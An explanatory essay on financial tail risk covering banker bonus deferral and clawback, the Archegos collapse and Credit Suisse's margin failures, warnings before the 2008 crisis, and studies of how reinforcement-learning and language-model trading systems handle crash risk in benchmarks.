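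Senior managers can also receive part of their deferred bonuses after one year instead of three. If the trader in the first example were a senior manager whose whole bonus was deferred, they would have received $2.4 million before the crash under the old timetable and $7 million under the new one.

FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* reports that Sam Woods, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, said the changes would not bring back the "reckless pay structures" that contributed to the 2008 crisis. The regulators also want banks to link bonuses more closely to failures of risk management. That could partly make up for the shorter deferral, but only if the bank notices the failure within four years.

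The new rules became compulsory in January 2026 for banks whose bonus year follows the calendar. These banks could also apply some of the changes to bonuses from earlier years that they had not yet fully paid, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*. It is too early to measure the rules' effect on risk.

### Have deferral and clawback reduced risk?

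The best evidence comes from Britain's first round of reforms. Kleymenova and Tuna, in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), found that British banks took less risk after the new pay rules and contributed less to risk across the financial system. More of their chief executives also left voluntarily, which suggests that some disliked the new terms. Regulators were raising capital requirements and supervising banks more closely in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the pay rules.

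In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp show why deferring bonuses for longer could make matters worse. Managers value a bonus less if they have to wait for it, so a bank has to promise more money to create the same incentive. Shareholders may settle for less care instead. Moderate deferral reliably helps only when managers have good offers elsewhere. The bank then has to pay them well anyway, and making them wait gives them more reason to avoid later losses. In the model, very long deferral always leads managers to take less care.

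The model does not specify how many years are too long, because that depends on how quickly the results of a decision become known. Four years may be enough to expose a badly written mortgage, but is much less likely to expose a risk that causes a loss once in twenty years.

Banks rarely claw back money they have already paid. Canceling a deferred bonus is much easier than suing a former employee who has paid tax on a bonus and perhaps spent it. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan recovered about two years' pay from each of the managers most responsible, partly by canceling shares they had not yet received.

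In one of the largest clawback cases, the American bank Wells Fargo took back about $136 million in 2016 and 2017 from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of its branch business, Carrie Tolstedt. The bank acted after it came to light that employees trying to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. Only about $28 million was pay that one of the two executives had already received, and the rest was shares and options that the bank could cancel.

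## How did Archegos hide its exposure from the banks that financed it?

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, in March 2021. It then took back about $70 million in pay, including bonuses it had already paid, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, which means it managed his family's wealth. At least seven banks had financed its bets on a small group of stocks, and none of them knew how much it had bet through the others.

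### Total return swaps

Hedge funds and similar investors usually borrow through a prime broker, a division of a bank that holds their securities and lends them money and shares. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote for the bank's board, gives the example of an investor with $5,000 who wants to bet $25,000 on a stock. The investor can borrow the other $20,000 from the prime broker and buy the shares.

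The investor can instead use a total return swap. The bank agrees to pay the investor any rise in the value of $25,000 of the stock, and the investor agrees to pay the bank interest plus any fall. The investor deposits the $5,000 with the bank as initial margin. Under either arrangement, the investor gains $3,000 before interest if the stock rises to $28,000, and loses $3,000 before interest if it falls to $22,000.

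To avoid betting against its client, the bank usually buys $25,000 of the stock itself, so any gain on the shares covers what it owes the client. As the swap's value changes, the two sides settle the difference through payments called variation margin. If the client stops paying, the bank sells the shares, and the initial margin should cover any further fall in the price before the sale is complete.

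An investor who owns more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares normally has to say so publicly. With a swap, the bank owns the shares and the investor has only a contract with the bank, so Hwang's name did not appear in these disclosures. Family offices like Archegos are also exempt from filing many of the reports that hedge funds send to regulators.

### Six brokers and one stock

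Suppose a company's tradable shares are worth $20 billion, and $400 million of them trade on a normal day. An investor enters into swaps on $1.6 billion of the shares with each of six brokers and deposits 15% as initial margin.

| | What one broker sees | All six brokers together |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the position | $1.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Share of the tradable stock | 8% | 48% |
| Days of normal trading | 4 | 24 |
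| Initial margin | $240 million | $1.44 billion |

A broker that knows only its own position might expect to sell its shares at an average of 10% below their price when the client stopped paying. It would lose $160 million, which the margin would cover. But if all six brokers sell at once and get an average of 30% below that price, each loses $480 million, which is $240 million more than its margin covers. A broker that sells before the others may avoid a loss, so each has a reason to sell first.

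The same purchases push the price up while the investor is building the position. If the stock rises by 20%, the brokers owe the investor $1.92 billion in variation margin, which is enough initial margin for another $12.8 billion of swaps. The brokers hedge those swaps by buying more shares, which may raise the price again. The investor's record looks excellent, but nobody could sell half of a company's tradable shares at that price.

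### The collapse

Hwang's previous firm, the hedge fund Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. He returned his clients' money and turned the firm into Archegos, a family office with about $500 million. Its capital grew from $1.5 billion in April 2020 to $8.1 billion at the start of 2021. At its peak it managed $36 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b*.

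Archegos's largest position was in the media company ViacomCBS. On Monday, March 22, 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares and convertible stock. Its share price fell 6.7% that day and kept falling over the next two. On Wednesday, Tencent Music, another large Archegos holding, dropped about 20%. On Tuesday, Archegos had $606 million more at Credit Suisse than the bank required. By Wednesday that excess was gone, and Archegos had to pay another $177 million.

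That evening Credit Suisse warned Archegos that it would demand more than $2.5 billion the next day. Archegos replied that it could not meet that demand or any other bank's, although it still said it had $20 billion in capital. On Thursday evening it told its banks that it had only $9 billion to $10 billion left, against $70 billion of bets on rising prices and $50 billion on falling ones. It asked them to hold off while it sold its positions gradually, but they refused.

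Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default on Friday morning and began selling. Goldman Sachs was already arranging sales of large blocks of shares, and Credit Suisse joined three of those sales without knowing how many shares Goldman was selling. On Saturday the banks discussed a plan in which an independent party would see all their positions and tell each bank how much it could sell. Goldman, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined. On Sunday, Credit Suisse, UBS and the Japanese bank Nomura agreed to coordinate their sales. Credit Suisse was still selling in April.

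| Bank | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | about $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | about $1 billion |
| UBS | about $774 million |
| Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo | immaterial |

The three banks that coordinated their sales suffered about 90% of these losses. This doesn't prove coordination was a mistake, because banks with more shares left to sell also had more reason to cooperate. Coordination was also legally risky. Lawyers attended every call to make sure no bank revealed its positions, but the Justice Department still investigated whether the talks amounted to collusion. It closed the case in 2026 without charges, according to The Business Times' *Bank collusion probe in Archegos meltdown closes without charges in US*.

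The faster sellers, Goldman and Morgan Stanley, also faced claims of insider trading from investors in the companies that Archegos had bet on. An appeals court rejected the claims in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) reports.

### What Credit Suisse could see

Until 2019, Credit Suisse required an average initial margin of 20% on Archegos's swaps. Archegos asked for better terms, and the bank lowered the rate to 7.5%. At the time, most of the swaps were bets on falling prices, and they partly offset the shares that Archegos had bought with ordinary loans. Within a year, most were bets on rising prices, but the bank did not restore the old rate.

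The margin was also fixed in dollars for the life of each swap, typically two years. If $100 million of stock doubled in value, a $7.5 million deposit fell from 7.5% of the position to 3.75%. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps had dropped to 5.9%. The bank could have demanded more at three days' notice, but staff considered this a "nuclear" option that might drive the client away.

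Archegos also exceeded the bank's risk limits for most of its last year. One limit applied to "potential exposure", an estimate of the bank's loss if the client defaulted. Like VaR, the estimate left out the worst outcomes, in this case the worst 5%. The limit was $20 million, and by August 2020 the estimate was almost $530 million. Staff had stopped trusting the estimates after a change in the model, and they had some reason to. On March 5, 2021, three weeks before the default, the model's estimate was about $220,000.

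The other limit capped losses in a simulated market crash at $250 million. In July 2020 the simulated loss reached $828 million. The prime brokerage staff persuaded the risk managers to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week", but the simulated loss was still nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's internal credit rating and raised both limits.

The bank had asked Archegos to add bets against share indexes rather than post more margin. These bets lowered the simulated losses because the scenario assumed that all shares would fall together. Suppose a client has bet $5 billion on a few stocks and $4 billion against an index. If every share falls by 20%, the client loses only $200 million, but if only the chosen stocks fall, the loss is $1 billion. The index bets therefore hid much of the risk that ViacomCBS shares would fall on their own.

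Some of the bank's analysts understood the danger. In February 2021 one wrote to the head of the prime brokerage risk unit, warning that if a large position ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The head of the unit, who had previously handled the Archegos account as a salesman, later said he had not focused on that passage.

A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk. When the committee returned to the subject on March 8, 2021, Archegos's positions at the bank totaled about $21 billion, around four times the next-largest swap client's. If the bank had applied its rules for Archegos's ordinary loans to the swaps, it would have required about $3 billion more margin. Staff had proposed terms that required about $1.3 billion. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos had not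 accepted new terms by the middle of the following week.

Archegos kept putting off the discussion, and between March 11 and 19 it withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains. The bank owed it that money but could have demanded more initial margin at the same time. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on March 24.

Credit Suisse earned about $17 million from Archegos in 2020 and was on course to earn $40 million in 2021. Even at the higher rate, the bank would have needed almost 140 years to earn back its loss on Archegos. It had also had a warning in March 2020, when it lost $214 million after another fund, Malachite, exceeded its limits and defaulted. Like Archegos, Malachite had fixed margins.

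### Was the risk hidden or tolerated?

Prosecutors argued that Hwang lied to the banks about his portfolio to borrow more, and that he used the money to push up share prices. His lawyer told the jury that the trading was legal. According to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, the defense got a former Archegos trader to agree that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had once lifted ViacomCBS's share price.

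In July 2024 the jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, and in November the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Patrick Halligan, Archegos's former chief financial officer, received eight years. Edward Imperatore, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2024), called the definition of market manipulation "a murky area of the law" but doubted that an appeal would succeed. In January 2026 Hwang was free on bail during his appeal and had applied for a presidential pardon, The Edge Singapore reported.

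The verdict supports the view that Archegos hid its risk. The Credit Suisse report also finds that Archegos probably deceived the bank, but concludes that the risks "were not hidden". Archegos refused to answer specific questions about its positions at other banks, yet it told Credit Suisse several times that they were similar to its positions there. A lender that gets no clear answer can assume the worst and require enough margin to cover it. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* concludes that the bank was more afraid of losing the client than of the risk.

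Differences between the banks also suggest that tolerance contributed more than concealment to Credit Suisse's problem. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other prime brokers required higher margins and adjusted them as positions changed. Those banks could not see Archegos's total exposure either, yet several lost almost nothing. However, they limited their losses partly by selling first, which not every bank could have done. Concealment better explains how Archegos could build such large positions across so many banks.

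### What regulators changed

The SEC proposed a rule in December 2021 that would have made investors report large swap positions. The positions would also have become public, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. The SEC dropped the proposal in June 2025 (freewritings.law, 2025). A bill to make large family offices register with the SEC passed a House committee in 2021 but never became law.

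Regulators now have more information than they had during the collapse. Since November 2021, dealers have had to report individual share-based swaps to central databases that regulators can search. The public version of this data leaves out clients' names, so a bank still can't add up its client's bets elsewhere.

Having information is not always enough. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that American rules already required swap dealers to file quarterly risk reports with regulators and to have their board or chief executive review them.

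In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS $268.5 million for the Archegos failures of Credit Suisse, which UBS had taken over. The Bank of England's supervisory arm fined it another £87 million. The two fines equaled about 7% of Credit Suisse's original loss. In December 2024 the Basel Committee issued guidelines that call on banks to obtain more information from clients like Archegos and to set margins that reflect their risk.

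Some banks tightened their limits without waiting for new rules, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost heavily on some large positions and came under pressure from its lenders. It sold its portfolio of listed shares to a single buyer, the hedge fund Citadel. A sale like this spares lenders the race to sell that followed Archegos's default.

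Even detailed reports can leave regulators with a poor idea of a fund's risk. Since the 2008 crisis, many American hedge funds have had to report their exposures to the SEC on a confidential form, Form PF. Family offices do not have to file it. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), by Flood and Monin of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tested how precise the form was.

The researchers simulated many funds that held shares and sold pairs of put and call options, and adjusted the holdings until every fund's form was identical. They then calculated each fund's actual risk from its full list of positions, using several versions of VaR and expected shortfall. When the funds reported the same VaR, the riskiest fund was on average 1.42 times as risky as the median. When they did not report VaR, it was 6.35 times as risky. For funds without options, the riskiest was about 2.4 times as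 risky as the median.

These are extremes from a simulation, so they do not show how often real funds hide this much risk. Archegos's main danger would also have been easier to find, because a regulator with a list of its swaps could have added up the ViacomCBS positions. But a regulator who sees only totals and summary measures could easily miss a fund that sells crash insurance.

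## Why did warnings before 2008 change so little?

Most of the people who warned about the financial system before 2008 were describing a danger spread across thousands of firms, and few could do anything about it. By contrast, the Credit Suisse analyst who warned about Archegos was concerned with a single client, from which the bank could have demanded more margin.

### Who warned, and how precisely

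Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. In a May 1998 paper, the commission asked whether privately traded derivatives, such as swaps, needed more regulation. Born worried that large exposures could build up where no regulator could see them. Greenspan, the Treasury secretary and the head of the SEC publicly objected the same day. In 2000 Congress exempted most of these derivatives from the commission's control, and AIG later sold its mortgage swaps in this market. Born had identified a gap in oversight, but she did not predict who would fail or why.

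Claudio Borio and William White worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In August 2003 they told central bankers at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that low inflation did not guarantee financial stability. They argued that credit and asset prices could rise together for years while consumer prices stayed stable, and they wanted central banks to take such booms into account when setting interest rates. Their warning covered many countries and did not include a date.

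The concerns of Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, were closer to the eventual trouble. Around 2000 he privately suggested that Fed examiners inspect the consumer-lending subsidiaries of banking groups. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich did not take the idea to the full board. Gramlich was mainly concerned about abusive loans and foreclosures, and in a 2004 speech he still judged that the growth of subprime lending was good for society on balance.

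The economist Robert Shiller added a chapter on housing to his book *Irrational Exuberance* in 2005. That August he told *The New York Times* that prices could fall 40% after inflation over the next generation. This was not clearly a forecast of the crash, because a decline that slow might have caused few defaults. With inflation of 2.5% a year for 25 years, a house that lost 40% of its real value would still sell for about 11% more in dollars.

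Rajan (2005, in *The Greenspan Era*) presented his warning about hidden tail risk at Jackson Hole the same month, as his personal view. He also warned that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which banks had them, they might stop lending to one another, which happened two years later. But he expected the danger to come from banks keeping the first losses on loans they sold, whereas Citigroup's huge write-down was on highly rated tranches. He called the probability of a catastrophic meltdown small, and wrote that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system.

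### The replies to Rajan

The conference honored Greenspan, who was about to retire. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine. He argued that new financial products made institutions sturdier by letting them spread their risks and choose more exactly which ones to keep. He also argued that private firms were usually effective at protecting their own money, and that regulation could make them less vigilant.

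His evidence came from recent history. Share prices had fallen unusually far between 2001 and 2003 and defaults had risen, yet lenders had kept providing credit. Growth and inflation had been steadier for twenty years, and option prices implied that traders expected calm markets. Japan, which still relied on traditional bank lending, had suffered the most from financial trouble.

But American house prices had kept rising from 2001 to 2003, so the downturn did not show how lenders would cope with a fall in prices. Rajan had already pointed out in his paper that a crash in shares may do less harm than losses on loans, and that tail risk can take a long time to appear. Kohn did accept that people might overestimate the economy's stability and the power of central banks.

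His objection to regulating pay was stronger. He expected employers with long horizons to stop managers from chasing short-run gains, and many failed to do so. But he also warned that firms would evade pay rules. Companies had responded to Congress's 1993 change in the taxation of executive pay by granting more stock options. Banks later responded to Europe's cap on bonuses by raising salaries.

Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was harsher, calling the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005). He compared finance to transportation, where people had gradually come to rely on vehicles that others owned and operated.

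The economist Hyun Song Shin was more sympathetic to Rajan's diagnosis. An investor can sell easily only if others want to buy, so markets depend on people wanting to do different things. Shin compared markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which made the swaying worse. A thousand people are very unlikely to walk in step by chance, but quite likely to if they are all reacting to the same bridge.

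### What mortgage analysts expected

Rajan worried about risks that managers hid from investors, but in the mortgage market, analysts had put the risk in writing. In August 2005, a bank's analysts published five scenarios for house prices, with a probability for each. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the scenarios without naming the bank. A passage quoted by Econlib identifies it as Lehman Brothers and gives more of the predicted losses.

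| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Losses on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1% to 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1% to 6% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | 1% to 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell slightly more than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008, market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on similar deals, so the analysts had estimated the damage quite accurately.

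The probability-weighted average loss is between 3% and 7%, which would have seemed manageable. But the same figures gave a one-in-five chance of losing at least 11%. Every deal depended on house prices, so losses that large would probably hit many deals at once. The analysts' own tables showed that a meltdown would cause widespread defaults and downgrades, even among highly rated securities, but they did not discuss this.

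Other banks' analysts also understood the link between house prices and defaults, although their data on subprime loans included no national decline in prices. One bank found that 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans began, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimates to a 20% fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35%, compared with an actual rate of 39%.

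Standard & Poor's was the main exception. In September 2005 it tested a 30% fall in house prices for half of the loans and a 10% fall for the rest, and predicted losses of only 5.8%, with no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank replied that their estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. But they were still optimistic about subprime securities because they considered a national fall in house prices a remote possibility.

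Analysts at one bank pointed out that American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. But 33 years is a short record for a rare event. If prices had an 8.7% chance of falling each year, regardless of what happened the year before, there would still be a 5% probability of going 33 years without a fall, and a 24% probability of a fall in the next three years. The record couldn't rule out odds much worse than most analysts assumed. Another bank's analysts noted that house prices had often fallen after adjusting for inflation. In Massachusetts, they had dropped by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992 even without that adjustment.

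Analysts were slow to change their minds once prices began to fall. One bank titled its update "Tentative stabilization" in February 2007 and "Near the bottom" in September, before using a title that began with "UGLY!" in November.

### What insiders did with their own money

Analysts may publish optimistic forecasts to please their employers, so how they spend their own money is a better test of their beliefs. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, sampled from the attendee list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with two groups of about the same size, one of stock analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and one of lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

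Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, or at least avoided buying larger ones. On average, the securitization managers did neither, and some groups were especially keen to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones during the boom.

This is good evidence that most of these managers did not foresee the crash. It is weaker evidence about top executives, or about whether the managers knew that particular loans were bad. People also buy homes for reasons other than profit, and large bonuses gave the managers more to spend, although the stock analysts earned bonuses too. The evidence also doesn't explain why the managers were optimistic. People who earn their living from mortgages may find it easier to believe that house prices will keep rising.

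### Mistaken beliefs or bad incentives?

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that mistaken beliefs about house prices caused the crisis. They reject the common view that insiders knowingly sold bad loans to investors who didn't know better. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Mistaken beliefs | Bad incentives |
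|---|---|---|
| Insiders' own money | Lost along with their clients' | Kept out of the products |
| Information given to buyers | Mostly accurate | False or missing |
| Loans that fail | Many kinds, once prices fall | Mainly misleading or misreported loans |
| Useful reforms | Lenders that can survive a large fall in prices | Better disclosure, and sellers who keep some of the risk |

The evidence in the first row favors mistaken beliefs as the explanation. The firms that created and traded mortgage securities lost so much on them that they nearly brought down the financial system. Some of the biggest winners were hedge-fund managers such as John Paulson and Michael Burry, who had little or no previous experience with mortgages.

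The types of loans that failed also fit this explanation. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% were making the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Only 12% were making a higher one, although critics blamed mortgages with low initial payments that later rose sharply. Among subprime loans from 2005 to 2007, 48% of those with fixed rates became seriously delinquent, not much less than the 53% of those with adjustable rates.

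But there is strong evidence against the claim that buyers got accurate information. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin (2015) found that sellers had misstated the borrower's stake in the home for 7% to 14% of the loans studied. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar ones, yet investors got no discount on pools that contained them. John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana (2016) looked for undisclosed second mortgages, investors posing as owner-occupiers, and inflated appraisals. About 48% of the loans had at least one of these, and such loans had a 51% higher delinquency rate.

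Even so, the direct effect of misreporting seems too small to explain most of the defaults. If misreporting caused the entire difference in both studies, it raised defaults by at most 10% in the first (14% of loans times 70%) and delinquencies by about 24% in the second (48% times 51%). The actual rise was far larger. Gerardi and colleagues found that the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than even the riskiest category of loans from 2004.

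Misreporting could also have contributed to the bubble. In a separate paper, Griffin and Maturana found that house prices rose 75% more between 2002 and 2006 in areas with a high concentration of lenders that often misreported, and later fell further. If false paperwork let more people buy, it would have raised prices and made optimistic forecasts look correct. Foote and colleagues doubt that bad lending practices caused the bubble, because loans with little paperwork, mortgages with no down payment, and lenders that sold their loans had existed for decades. They also admit that economists have no reliable theory of why bubbles start, so mistaken beliefs do not fully explain the crisis either.

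Beliefs about house prices probably account for most of the losses. Incentives help explain the false paperwork, and why so few of the people who were paid to sell mortgages checked whether those beliefs were wrong.

### Why it was hard to act on a warning

An investor who expected a crash in 2005 could buy insurance on subprime securities through credit default swaps. Suppose a fund with $100 million insures $500 million of BBB-rated tranches for 2% a year, or $10 million. Its clients lose 10% of their original investment every year until the price of the insurance rises. For BBB-rated securities from late 2005, that price did not change throughout 2006. The fund has steady losses followed by a large gain, the opposite of a crash-insurance seller's record, so its manager looks incompetent until the crash comes.

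Clients may not wait that long. Burry's clients demanded their money back, and he angered them by restricting withdrawals. Rajan had explained that, for this reason, few managers would bet against a trend even if they believed prices were too high. The economist Dean Baker called housing a bubble in 2002, and prices then rose for about four more years. Even at their 2012 low, they were higher than when he gave his warning.

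Regulators also had limited authority. The Bank for International Settlements and the IMF watched the whole financial system but could only advise large economies. American agencies had more power, but each supervised only some of the firms involved. More than half of subprime loans came from independent mortgage companies that no federal agency regularly examined. The Federal Reserve was a partial exception, because a 1994 law allowed it to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender. It did not issue broad rules under that law until July 2008, so its main obstacle was a lack of will.

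Rajan's own institution, the IMF, paid little attention to his warning. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had failed to foresee the crisis. It blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that large, rich economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Staff also saw little reward for challenging the accepted view. The office found that Rajan's concerns had not influenced the IMF's work program or main publications after his speech.

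### Telling a warning from a false alarm

The people who ignored these warnings had also heard many others. In 2005, some prominent economists thought the most likely crisis was a collapse of the dollar, caused by America's trade deficit. When the financial crisis came in 2008, investors bought dollars for safety. Greenspan had asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had driven share prices too high. The S&P 500 then doubled, and even its 2002 low was above its level on the day he spoke.

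A good track record isn't a reliable guide either. The bank analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for warning about Citigroup in October 2007. Three years later she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and other local governments in 2011, but no such wave of defaults occurred.

Statistical indicators can help, but they also produce false alarms. In 2002 Borio and Philip Lowe tested a signal based on how far lending had risen above its long-term trend relative to the size of the economy. It caught almost 80% of banking crises a year ahead, and gave a false alarm 18% of the time. Suppose a crisis begins in 3% of all years. The share of alarms followed by a crisis is then

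0.03 × 0.8 / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.18) ≈ 12%,

or about one in eight. A government that imposed severe restrictions after every alarm would usually have done so unnecessarily.

Some analysts think the crash itself was more foreseeable. Löffler (2009) argues that traditional risk models were adequate, but that risk managers either failed to use them or were overruled. Gerardi and colleagues partly support this view. They built a model of Massachusetts foreclosures using only data available by 2004. Given the later path of house prices, it accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among subprime buyers from 2004 and 63% among those from 2005. But the model needed the fall in prices as an input, and Gerardi and colleagues conclude that in early 2005 a reasonable person could still believe prices would not fall much.

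It was possible to decide on precautions without settling that question. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in a crash, it is worth taking when the probability of the crash is greater than *C*/*L*. At Lehman's own figure of 5%, any measure that would have prevented losses of more than twenty times its cost was worthwhile. Rajan made a similar argument without figures when he recommended inexpensive ways to discourage excessive risk. His critics could reply that the costs were also uncertain, as the 1993 tax change had shown. That uncertainty would be a good reason to reject a clumsy pay rule, but a much weaker reason to refuse to collect information.

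One call to a securities depository could have confirmed Markopolos's suspicions about Madoff. No similar check could show whether house prices would fall, but regulators could have checked Greenspan and Kohn's belief that banks had passed on the risk. They could have asked each bank for its total holdings of mortgage tranches, including those in conduits it had guaranteed, and for its estimated loss if house prices fell by 20%.

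The answers would have helped only if someone had taken them seriously. Citigroup's former chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that hearing about $40 billion of top-rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. He also said that a warning of a "one in a billion chance" that they could go bad would not have been useful.

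## Do AI systems take or hide tail risk when they are rewarded for measured results?

Citigroup's managers trusted mortgage securities whose track record included no national fall in house prices. An AI system that learns to trade from past prices can make the same mistake. Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward, which may be the trading profit or the Sharpe ratio. Other AI traders are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that read prices and news and then choose trades.

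### What a trading system learns from its reward

Suppose a system can hold government bonds or follow a version of the 1%-a-month strategy in which the monthly chance of a crash is only 0.5%. This version has a true yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.25. What the system learns about it depends on the training data.

| Training data | Average monthly return above the safe rate | Average result in the worst 2.5% of months |
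|---|---|---|
| Crashes at their true frequency | +0.5% | −19% |
| No crashes | +1% | +1% |

A system rewarded for its return or Sharpe ratio would choose the strategy over bonds in both cases. A reward that also penalizes expected shortfall could make the system reject the strategy in the first case, but not in the second.

Experiments on hedging support the first half of this argument. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (2024), François, Gauthier and colleagues trained neural networks to hedge options in a simulated market. When the risk measure in the reward gave too little weight to bad outcomes, the network added a speculative bet to the ordinary hedge. Giving those outcomes enough weight prevented this. These experiments show that the choice of reward matters, but they don't show that systems trained on real prices generally learn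 to sell crash insurance.

### Language models over twenty years

Two trading systems built on language models, FinMem and FinAgent, had looked promising in short tests. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.68, while anyone who held the shares throughout lost 20%. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* and got a gain of 5% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.40.

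They then simulated trading from 2004 to 2024. To avoid choosing only successful companies, they drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. The first three columns below are for stocks picked at random. The last two are averages across several ways of picking stocks.

| | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Average largest fall | Sharpe ratio in bull years | Sharpe ratio in bear years |
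|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35% | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28% | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 24% | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both systems did worse than buy and hold in both bear and bull years. A seller of crash insurance would have looked good until the crash, so these systems look more like poor traders. Li and colleagues found no statistically reliable sign of skill in either system.

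The bear-year figures are based on very little data. A bear year was defined as a year when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. By closing prices, only 2008 clearly qualifies, and 2022 falls just short. The crash of March 2020 doesn't count, because the market recovered by December. GPT-4o's training data also included text written after most of these events, although that should have helped it.

The same study tested four standard reinforcement-learning programs. With randomly picked stocks, each program's largest fall averaged between 9% and 18%, so they took less risk than buy and hold. But the programs could only bet on rising share prices, so the study can't show what they would do if they could sell options.

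### Tests that last weeks or months

Researchers can test models on recent or live prices so that the models don't already know what happened, but these tests are short. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. Buying and holding the stocks earned 0.4%. Eight models did better, and the best earned 2.5%. The largest fall in value was also smaller for every model than for buying and holding, perhaps partly because the models started with only cash and did not have to invest it all at once.

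The results depended heavily on the period. When Chen and colleagues ran the test from January to April 2025, when prices fell, every model did worse than buy and hold. From May to August, when prices rose, every model beat it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came last in the first period and first in the second, so an investor who chose the model with the best results from May to August would have picked the one that did worst when prices fell.

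*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days from August to October 2025, using live prices but no real money. All 21 gained on shares. The best, GPT-4.1, earned 6.3% and had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.64, higher than Lo's Capital Decimation Partners. But an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 50 trading days has a standard error of about 2.2, even for a strategy with no crash risk.

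These models could buy shares or hold cash, so they could have run a mild version of Lo's second fund, which copied the sale of a put by buying more shares as their price fell. The models tended to do the opposite. They cut their average cash holdings from 17% to 7.5% during a rally in late August, and most of them moved money into cash after a sharp market drop on October 10. Buying after rises and selling after falls copies the purchase of a put. Two episodes are not much evidence, but they don't suggest that the models had a general tendency to sell crash insurance.

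The models also traded on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and where the models could insure others against disasters more directly. One contract was a bet on whether Tether, which issues a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. If a bet on "no" costs 97 cents and pays $1 when Tether survives, the buyer will probably earn 3 cents but could lose 97. A model that mostly held such bets should have made small gains on most days. Instead, 17 of the 21 models lost money on Polymarket. One lost 58%, and GPT-4.1, the best at trading shares, lost 34%. No model had gains on more than 59% of days.

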